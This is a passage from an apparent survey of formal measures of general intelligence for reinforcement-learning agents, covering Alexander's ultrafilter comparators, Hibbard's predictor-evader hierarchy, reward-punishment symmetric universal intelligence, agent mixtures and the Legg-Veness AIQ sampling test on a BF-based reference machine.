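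The comparator is also transitive. Suppose π is more intelligent than ρ, and ρ is more intelligent than σ. Then the environments where π earns more than ρ form a winning bloc, and so do those where ρ earns more than σ. By property 4, the overlap of these two blocs is also a winning bloc. In every environment in the overlap, π earns more than σ, so by property 2 the set of all environments where π earns more than σ is a winning bloc.

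The comparator therefore ranks all agents without cycles, and adding a new agent never changes the order of two existing ones. Kirman and Sondermann's theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any way, but an environment's vote on one pair of agents restricts its votes on other pairs, so the theorem doesn't prove that only ultrafilters produce such a ranking. Alexander acknowledges this loophole but conjectures that it would be difficult to exploit.

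Ultrafilter comparators are also easier to prove theorems about than Υ. Alexander used them to prove structural properties, for example about teams of agents and agents that stop early. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen (2021) extended the comparator to agents and environments that use chance, and asked when agents built for one version of reinforcement learning can be converted to another without changing how they rank in intelligence.

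For instance, if one version allows all whole-number rewards and another allows only even ones, a wrapper around each agent can halve the even rewards before the agent receives them. Alexander and Pedersen proved that a conversion preserves the order of agents if it preserves which agent does better in each pair of corresponding environments and the ultrafilter is converted too. They showed that no such conversion exists between certain deterministic and random versions. They could not prove results of this kind for Υ, which they attribute to its infinite sums and incomputable weights.

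### What the comparator leaves out

The comparator's result does not depend on how much better one agent does, so earning 10,000 more than a rival in some environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander compares this to chess players' Elo ratings, which depend on wins, losses and draws, not on how convincing a win was. He also points out that every environment has an otherwise identical counterpart with all rewards multiplied by 10,000, so the size of a reward has little meaning by itself.

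Ignoring the size of reward differences removes the need for a common scale for success at chess and success at comforting a friend. But some differences in size don't depend on the scale. Suppose π earns 0.9 and ρ earns 0.1 in one environment, while ρ leads by 0.51 to 0.50 in another. Multiplying the rewards in each environment by a constant still leaves π with nine times as much as ρ in the first and nearly as much as ρ in the second.

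Under a free ultrafilter, results in any finite number of environments also have no effect on the ranking. A finite bloc can't win, since splitting it repeatedly would leave a single winning environment, which a free ultrafilter doesn't allow. Every bloc that lacks only finitely many environments therefore wins. Suppose π earns more than ρ in every environment of complexity up to a million bits, but less in all the others. Every free ultrafilter then ranks ρ as more intelligent. Under Υ, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines nearly all of an agent's score. Alexander objected that Υ favours agents that do well in simple environments, but it seems just as odd for success in any finite number of simple environments to count for nothing.

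A more serious problem is that a small share of the environments can outvote all the rest. Alexander suggests using the comparator to rank chess players. The agent plays each program in an infinite series as white in an even-numbered environment and as black in an odd-numbered one. By property 3, either the even numbers or the odd numbers form a winning bloc. If the even numbers do, the comparator ranks players only by their games as white, because removing the games as black from any winning bloc leaves a winning bloc.

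The same happens with finer divisions. If the environments are sorted into 1,000 groups by the last three digits of their numbers, exactly one group is decisive, and an agent that does better throughout that group ranks higher even if it does worse in the other 999. The decisive group can be divided repeatedly, and each time a single part will be decisive. This is presumably why Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible dictators". A free ultrafilter prevents any single environment from determining the ranking but still allows an arbitrarily narrow range of environments to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is success in a wide range.

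The comparator has no explicit weights, but the choice of ultrafilter plays the same role. It determines whether the winning blocs consist of environments that give rewards early or late, and so how much patience counts. If rewards can be negative, it also determines whether taking risks raises or lowers an agent's rank. One agent might stop after earning a modest reward, while another continues, earning more in many environments but losing heavily in others. Either can rank higher, depending on which environments form a winning bloc. Alexander regards the ultrafilter as a single parameter that contains all these choices. He thinks the definition of a concept that depends on arbitrary choices should leave them open instead of building them in.

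### Free ultrafilters and computability

Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter on all sets of environments. Logicians prove that free ultrafilters exist using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. According to Eastaugh, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are not enough for the proof. So although Alexander's comparator ranks any two agents, in most cases we cannot find out which one it ranks higher.

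Every free ultrafilter ranks two agents the same way if one does better in all but finitely many environments. If each agent does better in infinitely many environments, some free ultrafilter favours the first and another favours the second. When the list contains all computable deterministic environments, this happens with any two deterministic agents that ever act differently after the same history. Leike and Hutter's construction gives one environment that favours the first agent and another that favours the second, and each has infinitely many variants that differ later on. Ultrafilter comparators therefore have much the same problem as Υ, whose ranking of such a pair depends on the reference machine.

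Alexander concedes that Υ is easier to compute with than his comparators. He also concedes that two electorates can disagree about the same agents, but replies that they may measure different types of intelligence. Some scholars maintain that nobody can define intelligence. Alexander suggests that the impossibility of exhibiting a free ultrafilter vindicates them, though his theorems show that one can still prove things about intelligence. He argues that those theorems raise useful questions about other measures, even for readers who reject his own.

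One good reason to value the comparators is that their theorems hold for every electorate that meets the stated conditions. The argument about undefinability is weaker, because the impossibility concerns ultrafilters on all sets of environments, and comparing computable agents requires only countably many of these sets. We can list those sets and decide them in order. A set wins if infinitely many environments belong to both it and all the winning sets so far, and otherwise its complement wins. This defines a specific comparator for all computable agents, but the choice is still arbitrary because a different order can produce a different winner.

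A definite rule of this kind need not be computable. As Eastaugh explains, the economist H. Reiju Mihara studied elections in which the only blocs are those whose members a program can identify. He proved that any rule without a dictator could then be used to solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it, so none can carry out such a rule. Mihara's later paper, *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete rule without a dictator that uses an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves problems no program can.

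### Voting on a finite set of tasks

In practice, tests have finitely many tasks, so every ultrafilter on them has a dictator. Voting in a real test therefore has to give up one of Arrow's requirements. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues examined the options for ranking AI agents, with tasks as the voters, in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). They favor voting mainly because it requires only a ranking in each task, so nobody has to convert scores in archery and basketball to a common scale. Unlike Alexander, they let the evaluator choose how much each task counts.

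Voting rules for ranking agents can be compared by three properties. The first is that an agent that beats every other agent head to head should win. In one example, a pentathlon with three competitors, C beats A in most events and B in most events, but common scoring rules give a tie between A and C. The second is that if two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, the combined set should too. No deterministic voting rule has both of these properties. The third is that adding near-copies of an agent should not change the ranking. Elo lacks this property. Suppose A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52% and A beats C in 90%. After ten copies of B join the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

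Lanctot and colleagues prefer a method called maximal lotteries, which has all three properties. It assigns probabilities to the agents so that no other assignment would win a vote against it on average. In the cycle of π, ρ and σ, each agent gets a probability of one third, so none ranks above the others. This is a sensible result for a test, but it gives up the complete ranking that Υ and Alexander's comparators provide.

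### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

Another way to avoid weights is to sort environments into levels and score an agent by the highest level it passes. Hibbard proposed such a measure in 2011 in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*. He wanted to address two of his complaints about Υ, that harder environments usually count for less and that agents get no time to learn before scoring begins.

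His environments are opponents in a game. In each round, a predictor and an evader each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The predictor is the agent under test. It wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The predictor passes against an evader if it wins every round from some point on, however long that takes. A blind agent can't pass against both an evader that always chooses 0 and one that always chooses 1, because it plays the same list of digits against each.

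The levels depend on how much computing time the evaders use. Hibbard takes a list of primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Level m contains the evaders whose running time eventually stays below the largest value reached so far by any of the first m functions. He suggests starting the list with the constants from 1 to 100, followed by n, 2n, 3n and so on up to 100n. Evaders in level 50 then eventually take fewer than 50 steps per round, and those in level 150 eventually take fewer than 50n steps in round n. An agent's score is the highest level at which it passes against every evader. Alexander and Hibbard later corrected a small error in the definition by defining an evader's running time in each round as the longest it could take for any sequence of predictions.

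Every level has a predictor that passes it. In round n, this predictor runs the first n programs in a list of all programs, with a time limit for each. It ignores any program that conflicts with the evader's past choices and predicts the output of the first one that remains. If that prediction is wrong, the predictor ignores the program from then on, so each wrong program can cause at most one mistake. Suppose the evader is program 500. Once the predictor has begun to consider that program and the time limit is long enough, the 499 programs before it can cause at most 499 more mistakes.

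No agent with a primitive recursive running time passes every level. An evader can run the agent's program to find out what it will predict, then choose the opposite digit. This takes more time than the agent uses, but the evader's running time is still primitive recursive, so the evader belongs to some level. A higher score therefore requires more computing time, and Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important component of intelligence on his measure, whereas Υ does not depend on them.

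Hibbard's measure addresses both of his complaints, since harder levels count for more and early mistakes don't lower the score. But a single failure against an easy evader limits the score, even if the agent beats every other evader, whereas Υ averages over environments. The results of any finite number of rounds are also irrelevant to the score, because an agent that has lost a million rounds could still win all the rest. With Υ, we can at least compute better and better lower estimates of a computable agent's score.

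Alexander and Hibbard proved that no program can determine which of two predictors has the higher score. Suppose one predictor always chooses 1, and another does the same until some program M stops, then switches to a much better strategy. The second predictor scores higher only if M stops, so a program that could compare the two would solve the halting problem.

Hibbard also defined a version for finite state machines, which avoids this difficulty. Level m contains all evaders with at most m states, and the score is a pair (m, t), where t is the round after which the agent makes no more mistakes against any of them. A lower t means faster learning. When two finite machines play each other, the game eventually repeats itself, so a program could in principle compute the score, but this would take far too long because there are about 10^26 ways to specify how an evader with ten states behaves.

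The measure covers only one game, whereas Υ includes every computable environment that meets its bound on reward. Alexander and Hibbard reply that any AI that understands and obeys instructions could be told to play as a predictor, and the result treated as an approximate measure of its general intelligence. They admit that an AI might be excellent at other things and poor at this game. They chose it because prediction seems closely related to intelligence, and because there is no best predictor, so the measure has no maximum. The connection to general ability is still an assumption, and a much stronger one than Υ requires.

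### Measuring growth rates

Alexander and Hibbard separate two ideas in Hibbard's 2011 measure. The first is to score an agent by how fast the running times of the evaders it beats can grow. The second is to measure that growth by position in a fairly arbitrary list of functions. Any other way to measure growth gives another version of the measure.

They proved that real numbers can't measure growth fully. Suppose every function had a real number as its growth rate, with larger numbers for functions that eventually stay ahead of others, and no upper limit on the numbers. We could then choose functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, where the growth rate of fₙ is more than n. Now let

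g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + … + fₙ(n) + 1.

From round n on, g is larger than fₙ, so its growth rate must be more than n. This holds for every n, so the growth rate can't be a real number, because no real number is larger than every whole number. Real numbers may be unable to measure intelligence for the same reason, as Alexander suggested in his objection to real-valued rewards, though he and Hibbard don't claim to have proved it.

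They therefore tried other scales. Computer scientists usually describe running times with big-O notation, where O(n²) means at most a constant times n² for large n. An agent could have level O(n²) if it beats every evader whose running time is O(n²). Another scale uses ordinals, which continue past the counting numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. In one standard system, the slow-growing hierarchy, ω stands for the function n, ω² for n² and ω^ω for nⁿ. A fast-growing hierarchy reaches much faster-growing functions in fewer steps, so it can rank stronger agents but makes coarser distinctions.

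Free ultrafilters can also measure growth, with the rounds as voters. One function outgrows another if the rounds in which it is larger form a winning bloc. This turns functions into hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal values. The hyperreals embed in the surreal numbers, which make it possible to give each agent a single value.

| How growth is measured | Result for an agent | Main advantage | Main drawback |
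|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's list of functions | A whole number or infinity | Fairly concrete | One extra level has no fixed meaning, and all very strong agents tie at infinity |
| Big-O notation | A set of nested classes | Familiar and very fine distinctions | No single score |
| Slow- or fast-growing hierarchy | An ordinal or infinity | Differences reflect how much harder the opponents are | All very strong agents tie at infinity |
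| Hyperreal numbers | A set of nested numerical classes | The finest distinctions | Needs a free ultrafilter |
| Surreal numbers | One surreal number | A single score with the finest distinctions | Needs a free ultrafilter and an arbitrary embedding |

Big-O notation seems the most useful of these, because it needs neither an arbitrary list nor an ultrafilter, and two researchers would agree on what a level means. But it may be unable to rank two agents if each beats a class of evaders that the other doesn't.

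Changing the number system can also improve a weighted sum. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen describe a version of Υ in which certain agents all score exactly 0, even though some outperform others in a certain sense. The paradox disappears if the scores are hyperreal numbers.

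## Checking how a measure ranks combined, reversed and early-stopping agents

Nobody can calculate Υ for a realistic agent, and Alexander's comparators depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can write down, so it is hard to judge either by its rankings. But we can study how a measure treats agents built from other agents. For example, if one agent is more intelligent than another, we can ask what follows for a version of it that stops early or for a team that includes it. Alexander calls a theorem that answers such a question a structural property. These theorems are a useful check because people have intuitions about teams and agents that stop early even when they can't calculate a single score. When a theorem conflicts with an intuition, though, the intuition may be wrong rather than the measure.

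### Teams that choose a member after the first observation

Alexander's simplest team, A ⊕ B, combines two agents. Observations are numbers, and the team acts as A for the whole interaction if the first observation is even and as B if it is odd. Alexander proved that under all his comparators, if A is more intelligent than A′ and B is more intelligent than B′, then A ⊕ B is more intelligent than A′ ⊕ B′.

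The proof divides deterministic environments into two groups, those whose first observation is even and those whose first observation is odd. One of these groups is a winning bloc. Suppose it is the even group. The environments where A earns more than A′ are also a winning bloc, and so is the overlap of these two blocs. In that overlap, the first team acts as A and the second as A′, so the first team earns more. If the odd group is the winning bloc, the same argument works with B and B′.

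This property can fail if a measure averages rewards. In this example, environments with even and odd starts have equal weight:

| Agent | Reward after an even start | Reward after an odd start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A ⊕ B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A′ ⊕ B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A and B each have an average score more than twice that of A′ or B′. But combining A and B gives a lower score than combining A′ and B′, because the rule uses each of A and B only where it is weak.

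The comparators don't rank A ⊕ B above A′ ⊕ B′ either, since A′ ⊕ B′ earns more in every environment. This doesn't contradict Alexander's theorem, because its conditions don't hold here. If the even group wins, A′ is more intelligent than A, and if the odd group wins, B′ is more intelligent than B. The two approaches therefore agree on how to rank the teams but not their members.

This failure seems a weak objection to averaging. Two excellent footballers playing in each other's positions may well lose to weaker players in the right positions.

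### More general teams

A more flexible team takes the same actions as A and B until they first disagree. It then checks whether the percepts so far are on a fixed list X. If they are, it acts as A from then on, and otherwise as B.

Alexander proved that, under his comparators, a team that behaves in each environment exactly like agent A or exactly like agent B always ties with one of them. Either the environments where it behaves like A or those where it behaves like B must form a winning bloc, and the team ties with the agent it matches there. He compares the team to a politician who wins because he looks like Lincoln to Lincoln's voters, however he looks to Douglas's voters.

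With these teams, replacing each member with a better one no longer always helps. Suppose the ranking from top to bottom is A, A′, B, B′. A and B differ in their first action, while A′ and B′ take the same first action and differ in their second. If X contains every sequence of two or more percepts but none with only one, the team of A and B always follows B, and the team of A′ and B′ always follows A′, so the second team ranks higher. Alexander's theorem for general teams therefore uses the stronger condition that A and B are each more intelligent than both A′ and B′. The first team then ranks higher, whichever of its own members each team ties with.

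The result about ties shows that the comparators can give a team no credit for combining complementary skills, which seems like an important weakness. In the example with even and odd starts, the team B ⊕ A uses each member where it is strong and earns 0.9 everywhere, while its members average 0.65. The comparators still rank the team level with one of its members. Alexander points out that Υ can behave in nearly the same way if a contrived reference machine puts very little weight on environments with odd starts. He found no theorems for other forms of teamwork, which he thinks may reflect that real intelligence isn't a single thing.

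### Agents that stop when they have earned enough

Alexander also studied agents that stop early. The version of A that stops at r acts as A until its total reward reaches r, and then skips every turn. Skipping always gives a reward of 0, and no single reward is above 1. Alexander proved that if A is more intelligent than B, and B is exactly as intelligent as the version of itself that stops at r, then the version of A that stops at r + 1 is also more intelligent than B.

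When r = 10, the version of B that stops at 10 always ends with less than 11, because it had less than 10 before its last reward. B ties with this version, so B also earns less than 11 in a winning bloc of environments. A earns more than B in a winning bloc too. In the environments that belong to both blocs, the version of A that stops at 11 still earns more than B, because it either stops with at least 11 or never reaches 11 and earns the same total as A.

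(Alexander states the theorem for every real number r, but r has to be positive. If r = −5 and there are no punishments, A has to stop at −4, so it skips from the start. It then ties with any B that always skips.)

A simpler theorem covers environments without negative rewards. In these environments, an agent is always at least as intelligent as a version of itself that stops early, because stopping can only make it miss rewards.

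When environments can punish agents, whether stopping early ranks higher can depend on the measure. Suppose two agents quickly earn 1 in every environment, after which one stops and the other continues. Divide the environments into ten equal groups, and suppose the agent that continues earns another 1 in nine of them but loses 5 in the tenth. Under any ultrafilter, exactly one group decides the comparison. If it is the tenth, the agent that stops is more intelligent, and otherwise the agent that continues is. An average that weights the groups equally favours continuing by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the loss were 20, the average would favour stopping by 1.1.

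Alexander concludes that when environments can punish agents, a ranking of agents should depend on how risk-averse we are. Averaging assumes a neutral attitude to risk, which not everyone shares, because it counts a certain reward of 1 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 2.

### Alexander's open questions about Υ

In 2019, Alexander left open whether his theorems also hold for Υ. The table with even and odd starts doesn't settle this by itself because it gives equal weight to just two groups of environments, but we can build a reference machine that reproduces it. Let program 00 produce an environment with an even start, and program 01 one with an odd start. As on Hibbard's chess machine, all other programs need a long prefix, here a 1 followed by eleven zeros. The four possible first actions earn 0.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the even environment and 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in the odd one. A always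 takes the first of these four actions, B the second, A′ the third and B′ the fourth.

The two environments each have weight 1/4, and all others together have at most 1/4,096. A and B therefore each score at least 0.325, and A′ and B′ each score at most 0.151. But A ⊕ B scores at most 0.201, while A′ ⊕ B′ scores at least 0.25. The team with higher-scoring members therefore scores lower on this machine, even under the stronger condition that Alexander used for general teams, so his team theorems fail for Υ on at least one reference machine.

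His question about quitting has a trivial answer for Υ if r is positive, because no environment's total reward exceeds 1, so an agent that may stop at r + 1 never does. The question is more interesting if single rewards are much smaller than the possible total. Suppose no single reward exceeds 0.1, and the margin is reduced to match, so that A may stop at r + 0.1. In two equally weighted environments, B earns 0.2 in each, while A earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. If r is 0.2, B loses nothing by stopping at r. But stopping at 0.3 lowers A's average from 0.5 to 0.15, which is less than B's 0.2, so averaging breaks this property as well.

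Alexander asked the same questions about Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents, where an agent's score is the highest level at which it beats every evader. Here too, two higher-scoring agents can form a lower-scoring team than two lower-scoring agents do. Suppose A and B each pass level 5, but at level 6 each loses to some evaders that start with 0 and some that start with 1. A′ passes only level 4 because it loses to some evaders that start with 1, but it beats all those that start with 0 up to level 100. B′ is the same with 0 and 1 swapped. A′ ⊕ B′ then passes level 100, while A ⊕ B passes only level 5.

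Alexander doubted that anyone would prove interesting structural properties for Υ. He expected any properties that were proved to either depend on the particular choices in its definition or be so general that they were weak. His later work with Hutter and others produced one result that depends on such a choice and another that holds for any weights.

### Negative rewards and reversed agents

The result that depends on a choice comes from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021), which ext ​ends Υ to include punishments by allowing rewards between −1 and 1. The paper admits a computable environment if every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. With punishments, the total may not exist. For example, if an environment alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever, the running total never settles.

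They define the reversed agent π̄ as the agent that acts as π would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. It seeks punishment with the same skill that π applies to seeking reward. The reversed environment μ̄ behaves like μ but gives the opposite rewards. When π̄ interacts with μ̄, the actions and observations are just as likely as when π interacts with μ, and only the signs of the rewards differ. So

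V(π̄, μ̄) = −V(π, μ).

Suppose an environment lasts two rounds, and in each round choosing left earns 0.4 and choosing right earns −0.4. A learner starts with left, then repeats an action that earned a reward and switches after a punishment. Its reversal also starts with left but then does the opposite of what the learner would do.

| Agent | Total in the environment | Total in the reversed environment | Sum |
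|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Reversed learner | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Always left | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

These sums carry over to Υ only if each environment has the same weight as its reversal. Alexander and Hutter call a reference machine symmetric if K(μ) = K(μ̄) for every computable environment. Adding a bit to the start of each program turns any universal machine into a symmetric one. If the bit is 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as usual, and if the bit is 1, the machine also reverses all the rewards. On a symmetric machine, Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π) for every agent.

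An agent that ignores rewards is its own reversal, so its score equals its negative and must be 0. It loses in the reversed environment whatever it earns by luck in the original. This gives the scale a natural zero point. An agent scores above 0 only if it responds to rewards and, on balance, gains from doing so.

Alexander and Hutter expected readers to object to negative intelligence. They reply that if intelligence is the ability to obtain large rewards on average, an agent that obtains large punishments should have a negative score. But someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know the answers, and one might assume the wrong answers were deliberate. The absolute value of Υ would give such agents credit. Alexander and Hutter consider both measures valid. Υ measures performance, and its absolute value measures the ability to push reward consistently up or down.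 The signed score seems to fit a definition based on achieving goals better, because the tester sets the goal.

If we knew that an agent had a negative score, we could make it useful by reversing the rewards it receives. But on some symmetric machines, no program can determine the sign of every agent's score. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that first gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter a program. It then gives −0.51 and runs the program, with a final reward of 1 if the program ever stops. The total is 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't. Some symmetric machines give nearly all the weight to this environment and its reversal. On such a machine, an agent that enters a given program only if the first reward is positive has a positive score if the program stops and a negative score if it doesn't. A general method for finding the sign would therefore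 solve the halting problem. It is still unknown whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine.

Leike and Hutter asked in 2015 what properties a reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one answer. This seems reasonable, since treating positive numbers as good is only a convention. But symmetry excludes few biases. For example, if a machine gives half the weight to chess, its symmetric version gives a quarter to chess and a quarter to chess with reversed rewards. Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar condition for action names. If relabelling an environment's actions never changes its complexity, relabelling an agent's actions doesn't change its score.

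On a symmetric machine, reversing two agents also reverses their order. Alexander's comparators generally can't have this property. If the environments where "always left" earns more than "always right" form a winning bloc, the comparator ranks "always left" higher. Both agents ignore rewards, so reversing them doesn't change them, and "always left" still ranks higher.

### Exact scores and the Garden of Eden

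The scores of 0 were the first exact values of Υ for any computable agent. Alexander and Pedersen obtained others by making a machine symmetric for all environments except one, μ, and its reversal. If μ has a complexity of 1 and its reversal 2, everything else cancels for an agent that ignores rewards, and its score is

(1/2 − 1/4) × V(π, μ) = V(π, μ)/4.

If μ gives a single reward of 0.8 whatever the agent does, for instance, every such agent scores 0.2.

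Alexander and Pedersen then let μ be a "Garden of Eden", which gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it away the first time the agent chooses a forbidden action. One agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% in each cycle, and another with probability 99%. After 100 cycles, the first still has its reward with probability 37%, and the second with probability 10^(−200). Over an endless interaction, however, both lose it with probability 1. Both agents therefore score exactly 0, although anyone who needed an agent for a limited time would prefer the first. This paradox led Alexander and Pedersen to propose hyperreal scores, though they acknowledge that discounting would also remove it. The machine is contrived, but they conjecture that more familiar machines produce similar ties that are harder to find.

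### Mixing agents

The result that holds for any weights comes from *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023). Suppose an agent randomly chooses one of several agents at the start of an interaction, then acts as that agent throughout. In each environment, its expected reward is the average of those agents' expected rewards, weighted by each agent's probability of being chosen.

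It's easy to program such an agent, but harder to define it as a policy. A policy depends only on the history, so it has nowhere to store the result of the draw. Alexander and colleagues solved this by making the mixture infer the result from its own past actions. If Pᵢ(h) is the probability that agent πᵢ would choose the actions in history h, given the percepts, the mixture takes action a after h with probability

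Σ wᵢPᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(h),

where wᵢ is the weight of πᵢ and ha is the history h followed by a. For example, take an equal mixture of one agent that goes left 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. The mixture's first action is left with probability 0.5. If it goes left, the probability that it is acting as the first agent rises to 0.9, so it goes left again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

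A mixture that chooses between two agents once, at the start, differs from an agent that chooses between them in every cycle. In Legg and Hutter's environment that rewards alternating between up and down, "always up" and "always down" both earn nothing, so their mixture also earns nothing. An agent that chose between them at random in every cycle would be the random agent, which earns 1/8.

Alexander and colleagues proved that a mixture of agents scores the weighted average of the original agents' scores under any measure that sums values with non-negative weights. So mixing agents this way can't compound their weaknesses or produce new strengths.

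If a measure gives 0 to every agent that is its own reversal, then the scores of any agent π and its reversal π̄ must add up to 0. This is because an equal mixture of π and π̄ is its own reversal, so it scores 0, and by the mixture theorem its score is the average of theirs. Alexander and Hutter had argued this informally in 2021 with an agent that tosses a coin, and the theorem makes the argument rigorous.

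Mixtures also show that the team property fails on ordinary machines. An agent's Υ is the sum of what it earns after even starts and after odd starts. It can behave differently in the two cases, and in each it can reach any score between those of a worse and a better behaviour by mixing them. Suppose four agents each improve on one that does badly in both cases. A scores 0.02 more after odd starts, and B scores 0.02 more after even starts. A′ scores 0.01 more after even starts, and B′ scores 0.01 more after odd starts. A and B both score higher than A′ and B′, but A′ ⊕ B′ scores higher than A ⊕ B because it uses both of its members' improvements and A ⊕ B uses neither. With small enough improvements, this works on any machine where behaviour after each type of start affects the score. For agents that can use chance, the answer to Alexander's questions about teams is therefore no on all such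 machines.

### Which agents an environment can favour

Mixtures limit what rewards can encourage. Alexander and colleagues call a set of agents separable if some environment gives every member a higher expected reward than every non-member, or gives every member a lower one. They proved that a set is separable exactly when two conditions hold:

- Mixtures of members are always members, and mixtures of non-members are always non-members.
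- In some environment, no member has the same expected reward as any non-member.

The first condition resembles convexity in geometry, where a set is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points.

For example, no environment favours all deterministic agents and no others. "Always left" and "always right" are both deterministic, but their mixture isn't, and its expected reward lies between theirs, so it can't be lower than both. An environment also can't favour exactly the agents whose first action is fairly unpredictable, such as those that start with left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that always starts with left and one that always starts with right are both outside this set, but their equal mixture is inside it, and its expected reward can't be higher than both of theirs.

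In a related theorem, Alexander and colleagues proved that an agent at a strict local maximum of the measure never acts randomly after any history it can reach. Such an agent scores higher than every close agent, meaning one that takes each action with nearly the same probability after every history. The comparison leaves out agents that differ from it only in histories that never occur. Suppose the agent went left with probability 0.6 after some history it can reach. It would be equivalent to an equal mixture of two agents that go left with probability 0.5 and 0.7 there and otherwise act as it does. Its score would be the average of theirs, so they couldn't both score lower. An agent that acts randomly can therefore at best tie for the highest score.

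### One environment that gives the same scores

One can also mix environments, as the universal mixture ξ does. Alexander and colleagues used this to prove that, under certain conditions, an agent's score on a weighted measure equals its expected reward in one special environment. For Υ with non-negative rewards, this is the equation V(π, ξ) = Υ(π). The theorem extends it to other weights and to negative rewards. If the weights don't add up to 1, the score and the expected reward agree only up to a constant factor.

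With punishments, the theorem also requires every agent's expected total to stay between −1 and 1 at all times, as well as in the limit. To see why, suppose environment number n gives 1 in each of the first n cycles, −1 in each of the next n, and 0 after that. Every total is eventually 0, so every agent's weighted sum is 0. But if the weights are proportional to 1/n², the expected running total in the mixture approaches about 0.84. No matter how many cycles have passed, some environments are still giving rewards, and their running totals have grown large enough to offset their small weights.

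The theorem doesn't contradict Alexander's lemma that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence, because the special environment is random. An agent that blindly repeats another's actions may not earn the same reward in it. Suppose the special environment is an equal mixture of two others. One shows a 0 and the other shows a 1, and each gives a reward of 1 if the agent answers with the number shown. A blind agent can get the full reward in either environment alone. In the mixture, the expected reward is 1 for an agent that copies the number and 1/2 for any agent that ignores it.

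On a symmetric machine the difference is even clearer. Every blind agent scores 0, so none can match an agent with any other score.

The special environment doesn't make testing easier, because it contains all the environments in the measure with their weights, and for Υ no program can compute those weights exactly.

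## Estimating universal intelligence by sampling programs

No program can compute the weights in Υ, but a tester can draw environments at random without knowing them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned this idea into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. It works in four steps:

1. Generate random bits until they form a complete program for the reference machine.
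2. Run the program as an environment and let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of cycles.
3. Discard the program if it exceeds a time limit in any cycle.
4. Repeat this for N programs and average the agent's rewards.

The estimate is therefore

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × [V̂(π, p₁) + V̂(π, p₂) + … + V̂(π, p_N)],

where V̂ is the reward the agent actually earned in a single trial with program p.

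The formula has no factor of 2^(−length) because the sampling already applies that weight, and including it would count it twice. Random bits produce a given program of l bits with probability 2^(−l), so short programs are drawn more often and count for more in the average. In the toy case with environments A, B and C, suppose each has a single program, of 1, 2 and 3 bits respectively. Out of 8,000 draws, about 4,000 would give A, 2,000 B and 1,000 C, and the other 1,000 would give no environment. The generalist would earn about 4,000 × 0.6 + 2,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.2 = 3,600, an average of 0.45 over all 8,000 draws, which matches its exact score.

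The tester samples programs rather than environments, so every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, with the shortest adding the most. The tester therefore doesn't have to compute any complexities. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The drawback is that AIQ gives only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's true complexity.

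### Time limits and fixed-length trials

Legg and Veness discard programs that take too long to produce their next percept, as well as those that never produce it, because the two are not much different for a tester. Faster computers would allow a higher time limit and a more accurate estimate.

A tester also can't tell whether a program will keep its total reward within 1, as Υ requires. Discounting would keep the total finite and let the tester stop a trial once the remaining rewards were too small to matter, but it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness therefore chose undiscounted rewards and trials of a fixed length. Like any fixed lifetime, this length is arbitrary, and it affected the ranking of their agents.

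### The BF machine

The choice of reference machine determines which environments have short programs. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. Legg and Veness also considered a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which might match the real world better but would be much harder to build. They started with something very simple, Urban Müller's language BF, and added one instruction for randomness:

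| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| > and < | Move one cell right or left on the work tape |
| + and - | Raise or lower the number in the current cell by 1 |
| , | Read the next input symbol into the cell |
| . | Write the cell's symbol to the output |
| [ and ] | Repeat the instructions in between until the cell is zero |
| % | Put a random symbol in the cell |

In each cycle, the program receives the agent's latest and earlier actions as input. The first symbol it outputs is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next is the observation. With five symbols, the possible rewards are −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. The program ",." outputs the agent's action as the reward, so the best policy is always to choose the highest symbol. The program ",%." reads the action, replaces it with a random symbol and outputs that as the reward, so the agent cannot influence its reward.

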